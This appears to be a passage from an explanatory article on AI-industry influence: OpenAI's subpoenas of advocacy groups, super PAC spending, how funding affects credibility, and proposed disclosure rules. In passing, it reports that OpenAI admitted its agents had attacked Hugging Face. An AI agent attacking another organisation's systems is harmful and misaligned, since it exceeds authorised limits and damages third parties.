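OpenAI's demands were not limited to information about funding from Musk. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena that also asked for his private messages about SB 53, a bill Encode was sponsoring. Encode said Musk didn't fund it. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called the Midas Project, received a similar demand and said insurers then refused to cover his group. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem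 great". Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, replied that such requests are normal in a lawsuit and that the public deserved to know who was behind the groups.

OpenAI could fairly ask about Musk, but it is much harder to see why it needed a campaigner's messages about a state bill, unless the bill had something to do with the lawsuit. The subpoenas can't prove intent, but answering one is a real burden for a group with a few employees. Encode and the Midas Project both kept criticising the company after receiving theirs, though nobody can count the groups that decided not to start campaigning.

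The campaign against Bores may have been meant to warn other legislators as much as to defeat him. Its model, as Sledge describes it, was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which used a huge fund to punish candidates who wanted stricter rules. Bores's defeat could have served as a similar warning, but it also provoked a reaction. Public First Action said it raised $20 million in about ten days around the primary. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million to Leading the Future after OpenAI's employees objected.

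### What a funding link proves

A funding link gives someone a motive to mislead, but doesn't make a statement false. In a hypothetical set of 200 AI models, half are dangerous. A careful evaluator warns about 90 of the dangerous models and, by mistake, 10 of the safe ones, so 90% of its warnings are right. Another evaluator, whose donors like alarming results, warns about the same 90 dangerous models and 60 safe ones, so only 60% of its warnings are right. Its warnings are much less reliable, but a model it warns about is still more likely to be dangerous than one chosen at random.

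Funding matters most when nobody else can check the claim. OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so Redwood's donors are no reason to doubt that the attack happened. Nobody can check a forecast of a 10% chance of extinction that way, so a reader has more reason to ask what the forecaster, or the forecaster's employer, might gain from making it.

Better disclosure would help with that, and the most useful changes are fairly specific:

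- **Political nonprofits** could name their large donors. Through September, about 94% of the money raised by Public First's Democratic committee came from its own parent and sister organisations, so the filing mostly leads back to a nonprofit that keeps its donors secret.
- **Super PACs** could name the firms that finally receive their money. Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog has complained that this breaks disclosure rules. The network's super PACs deny wrongdoing, Bloomberg (2026) reports.
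- **Grantmakers** could publish every grant promptly. Manifund found that Coefficient's public database left out a $160 million grant and one of more than $70 million to Redwood.
- **Evaluators** could publish each large donor's share of their budget, and any shares in AI companies that their donors or staff own.
- **News organisations** could mention licensing deals, lawsuits and funded fellowships in the stories they might affect.
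- **Companies** could say which bills they support or oppose. Federal lobbying filings name the bills, but a company doesn't have to reveal whether it wanted them to pass.
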